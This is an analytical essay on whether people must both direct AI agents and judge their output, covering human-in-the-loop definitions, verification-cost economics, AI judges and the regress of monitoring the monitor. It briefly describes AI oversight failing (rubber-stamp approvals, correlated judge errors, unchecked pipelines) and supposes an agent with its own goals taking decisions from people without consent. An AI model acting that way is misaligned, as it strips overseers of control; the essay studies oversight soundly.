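# Whether people must both direct AI systems and judge what they produce

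## The claim that people belong at both ends

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can search files, run commands, edit code, and send messages, sometimes working for hours on a single instruction. As software firms handed more of their work to agents in 2025 and 2026, many of the people who use them concluded that a machine can do the middle of a job, but people have to decide at the start what the job is and judge at the end whether the result is good enough. They offer this view both as working advice and as a forecast about jobs. Others rely on the same idea when they call an automated system safe because a person oversees it.

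### Who makes the claim

In a June 2025 post reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Balaji on AI*, the entrepreneur and investor Balaji Srinivasan wrote that AI does tasks "middle-to-middle, not end-to-end". He argued that business spending therefore moves to the edges, which are prompting (telling the model what to do) and verifying what comes back. In a longer essay, *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic*, he added that the agents of the time could neither set complex goals nor properly verify outputs. Both claims were about the AI of the day, and he wrote in the post that all this could change once self-prompting and self-verifying AI gets going. By April 2026, in the a16z interview *Balaji on Why AI Raises the Cost of Verification*, he was focusing on price, saying that AI makes things cheaper to create and more expensive to check.

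The same idea appears in *The AI Sandwich*, an April 2026 podcast episode from Every, a company of roughly 30 people. According to the newsletter Platformer, Every publishes writing about AI, sells AI tools and now has AI write essentially all of its code. In the episode, chief executive Dan Shipper and Kieran Klaassen, who runs Every's email product, compare people to the bread and AI to the filling. (Each man has credited the other with the image.) Klaassen had built a way of working in four steps: plan, work, review and store lessons for next time. He found that he no longer had to think about the work step, and then the agents began to manage planning and review as well. He still wants a person for a conversation before planning, about which problem to solve, and for a session after all automated tests have passed, when someone clicks around the product and notices what feels wrong. The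 human steps have therefore already moved once, from planning and review to what comes before and after them, and he grants that the first may eventually disappear altogether.

Shipper argues more firmly in Every's *After Automation* (2026) that every agent needs a human, because someone has to point it at the right thing and decide whether the output is good. He expects this to remain true however capable the models become, since people will still set the frame within which a machine solves a problem.

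Addy Osmani, a software engineer who writes and lectures about programming with agents, thinks human judgment is now needed in a different place. In *Own the Outer Loop*, Osmani (2026) gives agents an inner loop of investigating, implementing and checking, and gives engineers an outer loop of deciding, approving and answering for the consequences. A month later, in *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates* (2026), he wrote that someone still has to choose the problem and the architecture, set the quality bar, decide which checks to trust, and decide when the evidence is sufficient to ship. Economists have described the same arrangement, which Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, also call a sandwich.

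Srinivasan, Shipper, Klaassen and Osmani all speak from experience, and some of them sell or invest in the tools they describe. Their statements are good evidence of how one kind of work currently goes. None of them tested the claim by removing the person from half of the jobs and comparing the results with the other half.

### A pipeline that fixes bugs

A company that sells accounting software online might build a pipeline, a chain of automated steps that runs without a person, to handle customers' bug reports. The pipeline reads each report, reproduces the fault, finds the cause, changes the code, runs the tests and releases the corrected version. Osmani (2026) describes nearly the same chain in *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, except that a fix that passes its tests must also be approved in a review before it is released.

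Direction means deciding what is to be made or done, for whom and within what limits. Here that includes deciding which complaints count as bugs, whether to fix the broken export button before the slow login page, and which parts of the code the agent must leave alone. Some of these decisions go into a specification, a written statement of the requirements a result must meet. Osmani gives a sample instruction for a small pipeline of this type. It restricts the agent to the stated criteria, puts billing, login code and the existing tests off limits, lists the checks to run, and has the agent open a draft for a person to consider. It ends with "Do not merge", which means the agent must not add the change to the main version of the code.

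Everything between the decision and the finished fix is execution. Final evaluation is judging whether the fix is good enough to ship. If an engineer reads the test results and then decides, the tests are evidence for her evaluation, but if a pass triggers the release, the pipeline has done the final evaluation. Similarly, an AI judge, which is a model that grades model output, may either advise the engineer or replace her.

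A human in the loop must approve each result or action before it takes effect, while a human on the loop watches the system and can intervene but does not approve each result. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish the two by what happens if the person does nothing. No result comes out if she is in the loop, but the result goes out anyway if she is on the loop. For example, an engineer is in the loop if each fix waits until she clicks "approve", and on the loop if each fix ships after an hour unless she stops it. Other writers use "in the loop" more loosely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also applies it to people who give feedback or label data.

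A human approval step can be worthless. An engineer who approves every fix without reading it is in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition, but they deny that she oversees anything. One cause of such approvals is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Another is the time, money and expertise it takes to establish that a result is right. In a sample pipeline that Osmani ran, a feature with no rejections took 7 minutes, and one with two rejections and a human decision took 56. The second figure includes the rework, so it overstates how long the decision alone took.

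Companies that cannot afford to have people read every fix have cheaper options. With escalation, the pipeline passes a case to a person when a rule requires it or the AI system's confidence is low. For instance, any fix that touches payments might go to an engineer. With a sampling audit, people review a random share of the fixes, usually after release. Or the company can have an AI judge check the fixes and accept the risk of correlated errors, which are mistakes that a producer and its checker tend to make on the same cases. If the agent and the judge both take "export" in the report to mean "print", the judge will approve the wrong fix.

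### Ability, cost and authority

"A person must direct the work and judge the result" can mean that machines cannot do either, that a human check is worth the time and money it takes, or that people ought to decide even where a machine would decide better. Defenders of the claim switch between these meanings, often within a page, and an argument that refutes one may not refute the others.

Srinivasan's remark that agents cannot set complex goals or verify outputs is a claim about ability. One solid success by a machine at choosing tasks or judging results would refute it for that kind of work. Success means doing at least as well as competent people on the same cases, scored by something neither side controls, such as whether the customer's fault went away and whether anything else broke. Failures by last year's models, however many, cannot establish the claim for this year's. The test must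 also account for what people supplied beforehand. If the bug report already names the faulty file and the behaviour the customer expects, fixing the bug demonstrates skill in execution but is very weak evidence that the agent can direct the work.

On the cost reading, a machine might be able to do the job, and the question is whether the human check is worth its cost. Suppose one fix in fifty is bad, the engineer catches half of the bad ones, and each review costs $15. A hundred reviews then cost $1,500 and stop one bad fix. That is worth the money if the bad fix would have charged customers twice, but not if it would have shifted an icon by a few pixels. Arguing against this reading therefore requires measuring, for a particular kind of work, how often the machine errs, how many of the errors people catch, what catching them costs, and what the errors would have cost. The answer can change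 as models improve or as reviewers tire. Osmani's working rule is a cost rule, since he would give a pipeline only as much autonomy as one can cheaply and reliably verify. The same is true of the plan of one interviewee in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), who wants a person in the loop across the energy industry at first and would then "incrementally release the human" as confidence grows.

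Klaassen says that anyone who wants a product to be their own has to say yes or no to it at some point, and Osmani writes that agents cannot inherit the consequences of a choice. Both claims are about authority, and greater accuracy cannot refute them because neither depends on machines being inaccurate. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* gives a legal example from defence, where national law makes a human responsible for lethal decisions whatever the system is capable of. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) apply the point to design. They argue that developers choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, and can require even a very able agent to consult its user before each action.

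Facts still matter to the authority reading, though less directly. If people do not understand what they sign, they lack the control that their signature was meant to give them. If keeping a person in charge of some medical decision causes more deaths, defenders of the arrangement have to say how many they would accept, and patients may disagree. Experiments cannot settle the moral disagreement that remains.

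Confusing the two readings causes practical harm. A study in which models outperform human code reviewers weakens the claim about human ability, but it doesn't settle who should be accountable for a release. A law that requires a signature isn't evidence that the person signing catches errors.

### Each result, a class of results, or the whole system

A person can direct or judge one case at a time, by making a rule for many cases at once, or by making decisions about the machinery that handles all of them. For the bug pipeline, the possibilities are:

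| Level | Direction | Final evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Each result | An engineer picks the report that the agent works on next | An engineer reads each fix and approves or rejects it |
| A class of results | The team lets agents fix display faults and keeps them out of payment code | The team ships display fixes unread and reads a random tenth of them every week |
| The system as a whole | The company decides to have a bug-fixing pipeline, and for which product | Managers look at complaints and outages each quarter and decide whether to keep it running |

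The level affects what the person can prevent. According to Baum and Laux, someone who reviews logs afterward or sets limits beforehand shapes the process rather than the single decision. A weekly audit can lead the team to stop next week's bad fixes, but it comes too late for the customer whom Tuesday's fix charged twice. Sometimes, though, that is the only level available, as in their example of a self-driving car whose emergency brake acts faster than anyone could intervene. A person can still adjust the brake's sensitivity, watch how it behaves, and adjust it again.

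Much of the apparent disagreement about people at both ends depends on whether the claim is about a whole system or each result. Shipper reports in *After Automation* that in one week of May 2026 a customer-service agent closed 81 of Every's 202 support conversations without a human. Nobody at the company judged those 81 replies before they went out. The customer service manager spends his time on the hard cases and on building the system that answers the easy ones. "Every agent needs a human" is therefore true of Every's system as a whole, but not of those 81 replies. Osmani likewise thinks it unrealistic for people to read all the code that agents now produce, and Klaassen objects to methods that keep a person in the loop throughout. None of the three defends the strict claim that a person must direct and judge every result.

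At the other extreme, the claim becomes too easy to satisfy. The military-ethics guide *Principles into Practice* points out that what "in the loop" means in practice depends on how broadly one draws the loop. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) includes requirements, design, development, deployment, use, operations and governance. On that definition it is hard to think of a machine without a human in the loop, because some person specified it, built it or switched it on. Shipper comes close to this version when he writes that any future AI from the major laboratories will still have a human behind it who gave it a goal.

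The weakest form of the claim can be equally true of a safe system and a dangerous one. Suppose there are two copies of the bug pipeline. In the first, an engineer reads every fix to the payment code and can halt releases at any time. The second has run untouched for two years. The engineer who set it up has left, nobody reads the fixes, and nobody still at the company knows how to turn it off. Because a person set up each pipeline, the weakest form of the claim is true of both, even on the day the second starts charging customers twice. Baum and Laux offer a criterion that distinguishes them. In their view, setting limits in advance counts as human involvement only while someone can inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits; a choice that nobody can revisit is just part of the design. By that criterion, the second pipeline now has nobody on the loop.

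## Theoretical arguments that direction must come from a person

Most claims about direction rest on experience with current tools, so they could stop being true with the next model. A few writers have tried to make more durable arguments that direction has to come from a person, based on the nature of goals or on how work is divided.

### The frame around the problem

On the Every podcast, Shipper says he thinks the human job is to choose the frame, meaning a view of what the problem is and what would count as solving it. He gives the example of someone who decides to treat a sore knee with Advil, a painkiller. A machine can handle everything after that decision, including the delivery. But the person might do better to stretch the IT band, a strip of tissue along the outside of the thigh, or to stop running on hard surfaces every day. Each remedy treats the same complaint within a different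 frame, and however well a machine works inside one frame, there is a larger one around it. Shipper adds that the decisions that teach people to choose between frames come rarely and take a long time to play out, so they leave little for a model to train on.

Even if every frame sits inside another, a person doesn't have to supply the next one. A machine could order the Advil, find after a month that the knee still hurts, and look up running injuries. The regress applies to people too. The runner who gives up pavements has not asked whether she should run at all, and at some point she stops asking and acts. The remaining claim is empirical, and Shipper words it that way. He expects agents to find it "very hard" to change frames well by themselves.

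Two studies from September 2026 concern what programmers call the XY problem, in which someone asks for help with an attempted solution, X, but really needs Y. *XYBench* (Yerukola, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 8,115 such questions. On questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, the models centred their answers on the underlying need 35 to 41% of the time, compared with 52 to 55% for the answers people had posted. When given a choice between a literal answer and a reframed one, however, the same models picked the reframed one 71 to 84% of the time. The way the questions were selected skews both comparisons. They came from threads in which somebody had already mentioned an XY problem, which makes the people look better, and the researchers had dropped questions for which GPT-5 preferred the literal answer, which makes the models look better.

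*XYEval* (Wu, Li et al., 2026), from Google DeepMind, added a confident but wrong suggestion from the user to tasks from six existing benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on command-line tasks fell from 67.4% to 36.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8's fell only from 67.9% to 61.7%. A general warning about such suggestions eliminated the drop for Gemini 3.7 Flash on those tasks but barely helped it fix bugs. In simulated customer service, the agents' private reasoning contained the right objection in about 92% of runs on average. But with an ordinary misleading suggestion, three Gemini models failed to raise the objection with the customer in 23 to 34% of the runs where their reasoning contained it.

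These results are much more consistent with machines seldom changing frames than with their being unable to. Yerukola and colleagues partly blame training that rewards literal compliance. However, both tests start from a user with a problem, and choosing what to work on when nobody has asked for anything is harder.

No such test can refute the version in Every's *After Automation*. Shipper thinks that even an AI that changed frames freely would have a person behind it who gave it its goal. In his view, agents lack goals of their own, unlike a toddler who wants to poke a red balloon with a fork, and their makers suppress the few signs of such goals because customers want compliance. He may well be right, but this is now a claim about where ultimate goals come from, and even the abandoned bug pipeline satisfies it.

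### The Novelty Bottleneck

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, asks a more tractable question: how does the human effort in a job grow with the size of the job? In Liang's model a job consists of E small decisions. A fraction of them, ν (the Greek letter nu), is novel, meaning that the agent cannot reliably predict what the person wants. Human effort, H, then has four parts. The person specifies the novel decisions, which takes effort νE. She also verifies the output (c_v E), corrects errors (c_c E) and breaks the job into pieces that an agent can handle (c_d E). Adding these up gives

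H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d)E.

In an example using Liang's simulation settings, a job has 1,000 decisions, 300 of them novel. The weaker agent gets 95% of the routine decisions and 30% of the novel ones right, so it makes 245 errors. Each error takes two minutes to correct if one unit of effort is a minute. The better agent gets 99% and 70% right and catches four fifths of its own mistakes, which leaves about 19 errors. The simulation omits the effort of breaking up the job.

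| Human effort in minutes | Weaker agent | Better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying 300 novel decisions | 300 | 300 |
| Verifying the output | 50 | 20 |
| Correcting errors | 490 | 39 |
| Total for 1,000 decisions | 840 | 359 |
| Total for 2,000 decisions | 1,680 | 718 |

The better agent cuts the person's effort by more than half, but doubling the job still doubles that effort. In Liang's terms, better agents lower the coefficient (here from 0.84 to 0.36) without changing the growth rate. Effort stops growing with the job only if all four coefficients reach zero, and the model allows no intermediate growth rate. Liang compares this to Amdahl's law in computing, under which a program that must run one tenth of its work in sequence can never become more than ten times faster, however many processors are added.

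The table holds ν at 0.3 for both agents, and on that assumption specification takes up five sixths of the human time still needed with the better agent. Liang concedes that ν falls over time as agents learn more about what people want, so this result may not show that people will mostly direct.

### What the linear growth rests on

Liang acknowledges that the derivation is "essentially bookkeeping". If each decision takes a person the same effort on average, total effort must be proportional to the number of decisions. In the simulations, effort grew as E to a power between 0.999 and 1.004, but the program drew every decision independently with fixed probabilities, so a different result would have meant a bug. Liang also cites a trial by the research group METR, in which 16 experienced developers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025. The trial is evidence about the size of the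 coefficient at that time, but it provides little evidence about how effort grows with the size of a task.

The conclusion is therefore only as good as five assumptions, which Liang lists.

In practice, a single instruction can settle thousands of decisions, although the argument depends on decisions being independent, so that settling one settles no others. For example, "leave the billing code alone" applies to every report that a bug-fixing pipeline receives. Liang answers that such instructions mostly shrink the coefficient, and that specification would still grow almost as fast as E, but does not derive that lower bound. If the number of novel decisions grew only with the square root of the total, a person would have to make 10 of the decisions in a job of 100 and 100 in a job of 10,000.

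Liang treats novelty as all or nothing, whereas a real agent may guess right 70% of the time. A good defence of this is that if every decision has a fixed chance of needing a person, the number that need one still grows in proportion to the length of the job. The defence fails if that chance shrinks as jobs get longer.

Verification requires someone to inspect a share of the output. Liang allows that trust in the agent could push c_v toward zero but thinks that calibrating the trust takes experience proportional to E. Automated tests and machine-checked proofs can keep human checking from growing in proportion to E. Sampling can too, when results are numerous and interchangeable. A random sample of 400 bug fixes estimates the error rate about as well whether the pipeline produced 10,000 or a million. However little effort checking takes, the specification term remains, because people who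 can recognise a right answer don't necessarily know which question to ask.

Liang's model assumes that the person knows beforehand what she wants. In exploratory work, people find out what they want by reacting to drafts, which keeps them involved throughout and strengthens Liang's case. The assumption can also fail in the opposite direction, when an agent has goals of its own and needs no specification from anybody. Such an agent, which Liang's model excludes, would eliminate human effort, but only by taking the decision away from people without their consent.

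The framework assumes that the agent does not learn during the job. If the agent did learn, and the chance of a decision being novel fell as 1/t, where t counts the decisions so far, the expected number of novel decisions would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., or about 7.5 for a job of 1,000 decisions and 8.2 for one of 2,000. Specification would hardly grow, although total effort would level off only if the other three terms shrank too. Liang considers this the most likely way for the framework to fail, but wrote in March 2026 that no system learned this way, because agents add to their working context during a task without changing their weights. Requiring a change in weights seems too strict, since an agent with frozen weights might still need fewer corrections over time if it kept a file of the user's earlier ones and consulted it. Comparing the number of questions and corrections in the first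 and second halves of long jobs would test this, but Liang reports no such count.

### Instructions as incomplete contracts

Liang's best reason for expecting ν to stay above zero is that people often discover some of their preferences only when a proposal violates them. This reason does not depend on the formula. For example, a person might tell an agent to take $10,000 and build an app that earns $100,000 a year. If she cares about nothing else, one sentence is enough to direct the agent, and one look at the accounts is enough to judge the result. But she might not accept an app that is legally doubtful or one that collapses in month six.

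Lawyers and economists know the same difficulty from contracts. A complete contract would state what an agent receives for every action in every circumstance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that people can rarely write one, and that designers of AI systems can rarely write a complete reward function, for much the same reasons. They cannot foresee everything, drafting is costly, and some of what matters is hard to describe or prove. Sometimes they leave gaps on purpose, expecting to renegotiate when they know more. Even an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

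In the main example, a robot earns its reward by carrying boxes across a room. Nobody has mentioned vases, so the robot knocks over one that stands in its path. A worker hired on the same terms would walk around the vase, because her contract also includes terms implied by law and custom, and she knows she could lose money, her job or her self-respect if she broke it.

So direction cannot consist of explicit instructions alone, but the person who gave the instructions does not have to fill the gaps. The worker fills this one herself by consulting outside norms, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want machines that can do the same. They doubt that anyone could give a machine those norms as a fixed list, since the right action changes if the vase is sacred or if the boxes hold supplies for trauma patients. A current language model has been trained on a great deal of text about vases and would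 presumably go around. It is less clear that it could fill gaps that people have seldom written about.

Contract theory also implies that the agent should sometimes hold the right to decide. When a contract doesn't specify what to do, someone needs that right, and joint profit is highest if it goes to the party whose decisions outside the contract affect that profit most. Sometimes that party is the agent, and then the best arrangement may be to sell the agent the firm. The equivalent for an AI system would be to give it the person's true preferences and let it act on them, if it had a way to learn them.

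### Inferring goals from behaviour

An AI system might learn what a person wants by watching her. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a limit on this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions. Her behaviour is p(R), and the observer has to infer both R and p from it.

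Someone on a diet who orders cake every day may love cake and be acting rationally, may want to lose weight but lack willpower, or may hate cake and always do what she wants least. Her orders would be the same in all three cases. In general, for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner (a rule for turning rewards into behaviour) that produces that behaviour from that reward function. One such planner produces the behaviour whatever the reward. More observation would not help, because the result holds even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

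A preference for simple explanations does not make it possible to infer what a person wants from her behaviour either. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged and makes the description hardly any longer. One of the simplest explanations is that the person wants nothing and just acts this way. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, less formally, that a sensible account of someone's wants and biases is more complicated than these. To find it, an observer needs what they call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Asking the person does not remove the need for such assumptions, because her answer is more behaviour, and treating it as sincere is already a normative assumption.

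The theorem fails as an argument for human direction because it applies equally to human observers, who still routinely guess what other people want and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not get from observation alone. A machine that had those assumptions, by design or through training, could reason from them as a colleague does.

The standard constructive proposal is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) set out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A person and a robot receive the same payoff, which depends on a quantity θ that only the person knows. The robot therefore gains by learning what she wants, and she gains by teaching it.

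In the paper's example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the robot, acting alone, makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49 and she thinks only of her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects this kind of choice concludes that θ is somewhere below 0.5, takes the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot infers that she is nearly indifferent and, without being told what to produce, makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

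This response to Armstrong and Mindermann accepts their point. The robot can learn from two staples because the game's designers specified how her actions depend on θ, which is a normative assumption. The choice of assumption also matters. In a navigation experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot served the person best when it modelled her as fairly rational, and worse when it modelled her behaviour as either random or perfect.

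Assistance games also assume that the person knows θ from the start, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) keeps that assumption. This is hard to reconcile with Liang's observation that people find out what they want by looking at drafts. If they do, there may be no settled θ for the machine to discover when the job begins.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to language models. Its agent keeps a weighted list of guesses about what the user wants and simulates the answers to a possible question. It asks only if it expects the answer to improve the result enough to justify asking. On household planning tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also did slightly better than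 an agent that always asked. Another language model played the users, and about two fifths of the preferences went unmet. But the experiment shows that more human direction at the start does not always produce a result closer to what the user wanted.

### The source of goals and the choice of tasks

Shipper's framer, Liang's specifier and the person who knows θ all supply goals that the machine lacks. None of these arguments shows that a person must also choose each task. In an ordinary firm, for example, the owners set the goal of profit but don't choose which invoice a clerk opens next.

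The same applies to the accounting company with the bug pipeline, which wants its customers to have correct books and to keep paying. From that goal, the complaints, the sales figures and the team's past decisions, a machine might work out that the broken export button matters more than the slow login page. It might also get this wrong, and no theorem establishes how often. How well a machine can choose tasks from a broad goal is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a queue of bug reports and a research programme, where experimenters have begun to let machines pick the question.

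People can also stop being the source of a system's goals without anyone taking that role from them, because what they want can change while an assistance game keeps θ fixed. If the company decides next year to drop small customers and serve large ones, the pipeline will keep ranking bugs for the old business unless someone tells it about the change or it can infer the change from what people do. Someone at the company must therefore be able to revise the goal, even if nobody there ever chooses a bug.

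## Theoretical arguments that a person must judge the result

A pipeline can pick the right bugs and still release bad fixes, so deciding who directs the work doesn't settle who should judge it. The most developed argument for a human judge comes from economics. Catalini and colleagues argue that the cost of doing work by machine is falling much faster than the cost of having people check it, and that the gap determines where people are needed.

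### The cost to automate and the cost to verify

In their model every task, i, has two costs. The cost to automate it is

c_A(i) = H_i / [K_C · (A + K_IP)].

H_i is the task's entropy, roughly how many hard-to-measure things the right answer depends on. K_C is computing power, A is public knowledge, and K_IP is a firm's private knowledge, such as its records of past faults. Doubling computing power halves the cost of automating each task.

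The cost for a person to verify the result is

c_H(i) = w(S_nm) · t_fb(i) / S_nm.

Here t_fb is the feedback latency, the time until it is clear whether the work was right. It is milliseconds for an error that a compiler catches and years for an investment in a new company. S_nm is the verifier's experience, which lets her foresee an outcome without waiting for it, and w is her wage, which rises with experience. More computing power does not lower this cost, and more experienced verifiers may raise it. If wages grow as experience to the power 1.5, someone with four times the experience checks four times as fast but earns eight times as much, so each check costs twice as much.

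The formula counts waiting time as well as reading time, because the verifier remains responsible until the outcome is known. This fits an investor better than a code reviewer, who may need only ten minutes to find a fault that would have caused an outage a year later. Dividing by experience corrects for this only crudely, since it shortens the wait for every task by the same factor.

Firms automate a task if c_A is below the human wage, w. They can afford to verify it if c_H is below B, the most that anyone would pay for the check. Four quantities follow:

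m_A = ∫₀¹ I[c_A(i) < w] di

m_H = ∫₀¹ I[c_H(i) < B] di

Δm = m_A − m_H

s_v = ∫₀¹ I[c_A(i) < w and c_H(i) < B] di

I[...] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it does not, so each integral is a share of all tasks. m_A is the share that machines can do economically, and m_H is the share that people can afford to check. The difference, Δm, is the measurability gap. The verifiable share, s_v, is the share of tasks that meet both conditions.

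The two conditions divide work into four zones. Catalini and colleagues name the zones and discuss the proof, the code and the investment; the pipe and the numbers are illustrations.

| Zone | Cheap to automate | Affordable to verify | Example | Tasks out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | A mathematical proof | 40 |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | Code that passes its tests but hides a security flaw | 30 |
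| Human artisan | No | Yes | Mending a leaking pipe | 10 |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Choosing which new company to fund | 20 |

With these numbers, m_A is 0.7, m_H is 0.5, the gap is 0.2 and the verifiable share is 0.4. The gap understates the danger because it subtracts the ten artisan tasks, which people can check but machines cannot yet do, from the thirty tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and give the risky share separately, as m_A − s_v. If computing power grew without limit, machines would do all 100 tasks and people could still check only 50.

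None of this establishes that checking requires a person, because the model defines the relevant kind of checking as human work. Once a check becomes measurable, as with an automated test of code, Catalini and colleagues reclassify it as execution. "Verification" therefore means whatever checking nobody has yet automated, and how much remains and how fast it shrinks are empirical questions. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), a theory of how firms will buy work from agents, similarly argues that agents often lower the cost of producing work more than the cost of defending it. It adds that if checking is hard only because nobody has invested in tools for it, the difficulty should fade as the tools improve.

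### Why human checking may not last

Catalini and colleagues think that even the present amount of human checking is unstable. One reason is that people learn to judge work by doing it. In the simpler version of their model, experience changes at the rate

Ṡ_nm = T_m + T_sim − d·S_nm,

where T_m is time spent on ordinary measurable work, T_sim is time spent on simulated practice, and d is the rate at which experience goes out of date. In the long run experience settles at (T_m + T_sim)/d. If T_m is 0.4 and both T_sim and d are 0.1, it settles at 5. If agents then take over most of the ordinary work and T_m falls to 0.1, it settles at 2, and at the same wage every check costs two and a half times as much.

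They call this the missing junior loop, and cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. One of the three, Wu, also presented this figure to a Californian town hall in *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not* (2026). The figure supports the first step of the argument, that firms need fewer juniors, but a shortage of people able to check AI output would take years to appear. The equation also leaves out time spent on verification, and so assumes that people learn nothing from checking. That seems wrong, and the same paper advises companies to train juniors by rotating them through supervised verification work.

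The codifier's curse concerns people who are already experts. The stock of knowledge available for automation grows as

K̇_total = δ(A + K_IP)(T_nm + T_m)_R&D + βT_nm.

The first term is deliberate research, with productivity δ. In the second, T_nm is the time experts spend steering and checking, and β is the fraction of that time that firms capture as data. Whenever an engineer rejects a fix and explains why, she produces a training example for the system that may replace her. She gains little by withholding her corrections, because a competitor can sell much the same ones.

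Catalini and colleagues also say that records of rejected work and near misses make checking cheaper. If an expert's corrections can train a better producer, they can presumably train a better judge too. In that case, the curse is a reason to expect final evaluation to need fewer people.

The remaining reason is that firms can profit from leaving work unchecked. The model measures the resulting harm as

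X_A = (1 − τ)(1 − s_v)L_a,

where L_a is the amount of work agents do and τ, between 0 and 1, is how closely they follow human intentions. (In this formula s_v is a share of the work that firms deploy, not of all tasks.) With 1,000 units of agent work, 60% of it verifiable, and τ at 0.9, X_A is 40. A firm chooses its checking budget to minimise the cost of checking plus ℓ·X_A, where ℓ reflects how much of the harm it has to pay for.

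Suppose again that reviewing 100 bug fixes costs $1,500 and stops one bad one. If the bad fix would cost customers $5,000, of which the company would refund $500, skipping the reviews saves the company $1,000 and costs its customers $4,500. The company would pay for the reviews only if it bore more than 30% of the harm. This is the most convincing of the three reasons because it doesn't depend on predicting how people learn. It is also the easiest to change, since liability rules or compulsory insurance would raise ℓ. Catalini and colleagues recommend both.

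### Unchecked work still ships

In the model, AI systems keep operating when people stop checking their output. Catalini and colleagues state that the shortage of verification does not hold back deployment, and Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, reports that companies often ship code that nobody has had time to audit. On this theory, AI systems need human evaluation to be safe but not to operate, so there is no reason to expect that the shortage of reviewers will guarantee people a place at the end of the process.

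The theory's case for a human judge covers only work that is hard to verify, so it does not require a person in every case where safety matters. In its map of future jobs, AI both generates and verifies work that is easy to automate and easy to verify, with no human in the loop.

The model probably also overstates the harm when no person judges the result. Its equation for productive capacity in measurable work is L_m = T_m + s_v·L_a, which counts agent work outside the verifiable share as contributing nothing. But a correct fix still repairs the export button even if nobody could afford to check it. If 99% of such fixes are right, the company gets most of the benefit, and whether it should worry depends on what the other 1% do. The model doesn't include an estimate of the error rate for any kind of work.

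### Who checks the checker?

A firm that cannot afford enough human reviewers can use an AI judge. Catalini and colleagues model this option by setting the cost to verify to the lower of the human cost and ξ/K_C, where ξ is the computation that a check requires. As computing power grows, ξ/K_C falls toward zero. But someone then has to establish that the AI judges well, and a second AI judge would need the same check.

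*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that validation by an AI judge is circular, because the judge's verdict is the same kind of thing as the answer it evaluates. This argument is too broad. It would also rule out code review by people, since an engineer's opinion of a colleague's code is also an opinion about an opinion. *Grading the Graders* (2026) takes a more useful approach and examines what ends each particular chain of checkers, which can be any of several things.

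A measured outcome can remove the need for a person to judge the result. If the customer clicks the button and the right file appears, nobody needs to judge whether the button works. But the measurement has to arrive in time to be useful, and it has to capture what matters. *Redrawing the AI Map* points out that in expert work, a non-expert may not notice errors even after the customer has used the result.

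A small proof checker, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, can also end the chain of checks. The proof may be thousands of pages long and come from a model that nobody trusts, but people need to trust only the checker's core, or kernel, which can be short enough for them to read. Once they have inspected the kernel, it can check any number of proofs.

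A sample judged by people can end the chain for a large class of results. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) treats an AI judge as an unreliable instrument and estimates its error rates from a small set of labelled cases. Suppose engineers label 400 randomly chosen fixes and find that the judge passes 95% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. It then passes 8,850 of 10,000 new fixes. If g is the share that are good,

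0.885 = 0.95g + 0.30(1 − g),

which gives g = 0.9. About 1,000 fixes are therefore bad, and the judge passed about 300 of them. The engineers now know roughly how many bad fixes got through, although they don't know which. If a tenth of the labelled fixes were bad, the 30% rests on only 40 cases and could easily be 20% or 40%. *Noisy but Valid* builds that uncertainty into a statistical test that keeps its rate of false positives below a chosen limit. The engineers would also need a fresh sample whenever the agent, the judge or the kind of bug changed.

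Economists encountered this regress long before AI judges existed, since a supervisor hired to catch shirking may shirk too. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, designed a contract that holds the monitor accountable for monitoring, even when monitoring takes effort and nobody else can see what the monitor sees. A company could similarly plant fixes it knows are bad and count how many the judge catches. This would reveal carelessness, but it would test only for the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

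No single method ends the regress for every kind of work. *Grading the Graders* cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program behaves as required. People can still prove particular programs correct. The theorem gives people no advantage over machines, though, because a reviewer who follows a fixed procedure faces the same limit.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) identifies a limit on evaluation that does not depend on computation. It describes an evaluator by the cases it can tell apart. A judge that cannot distinguish two fixes will give both the same verdict, even if only one is right. Only an evaluator that can make finer distinctions could certify that the judge misses nothing important, and someone would then have to certify that evaluator. The chain may be short, but nobody in it can establish that it has reached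 an evaluator who misses nothing.

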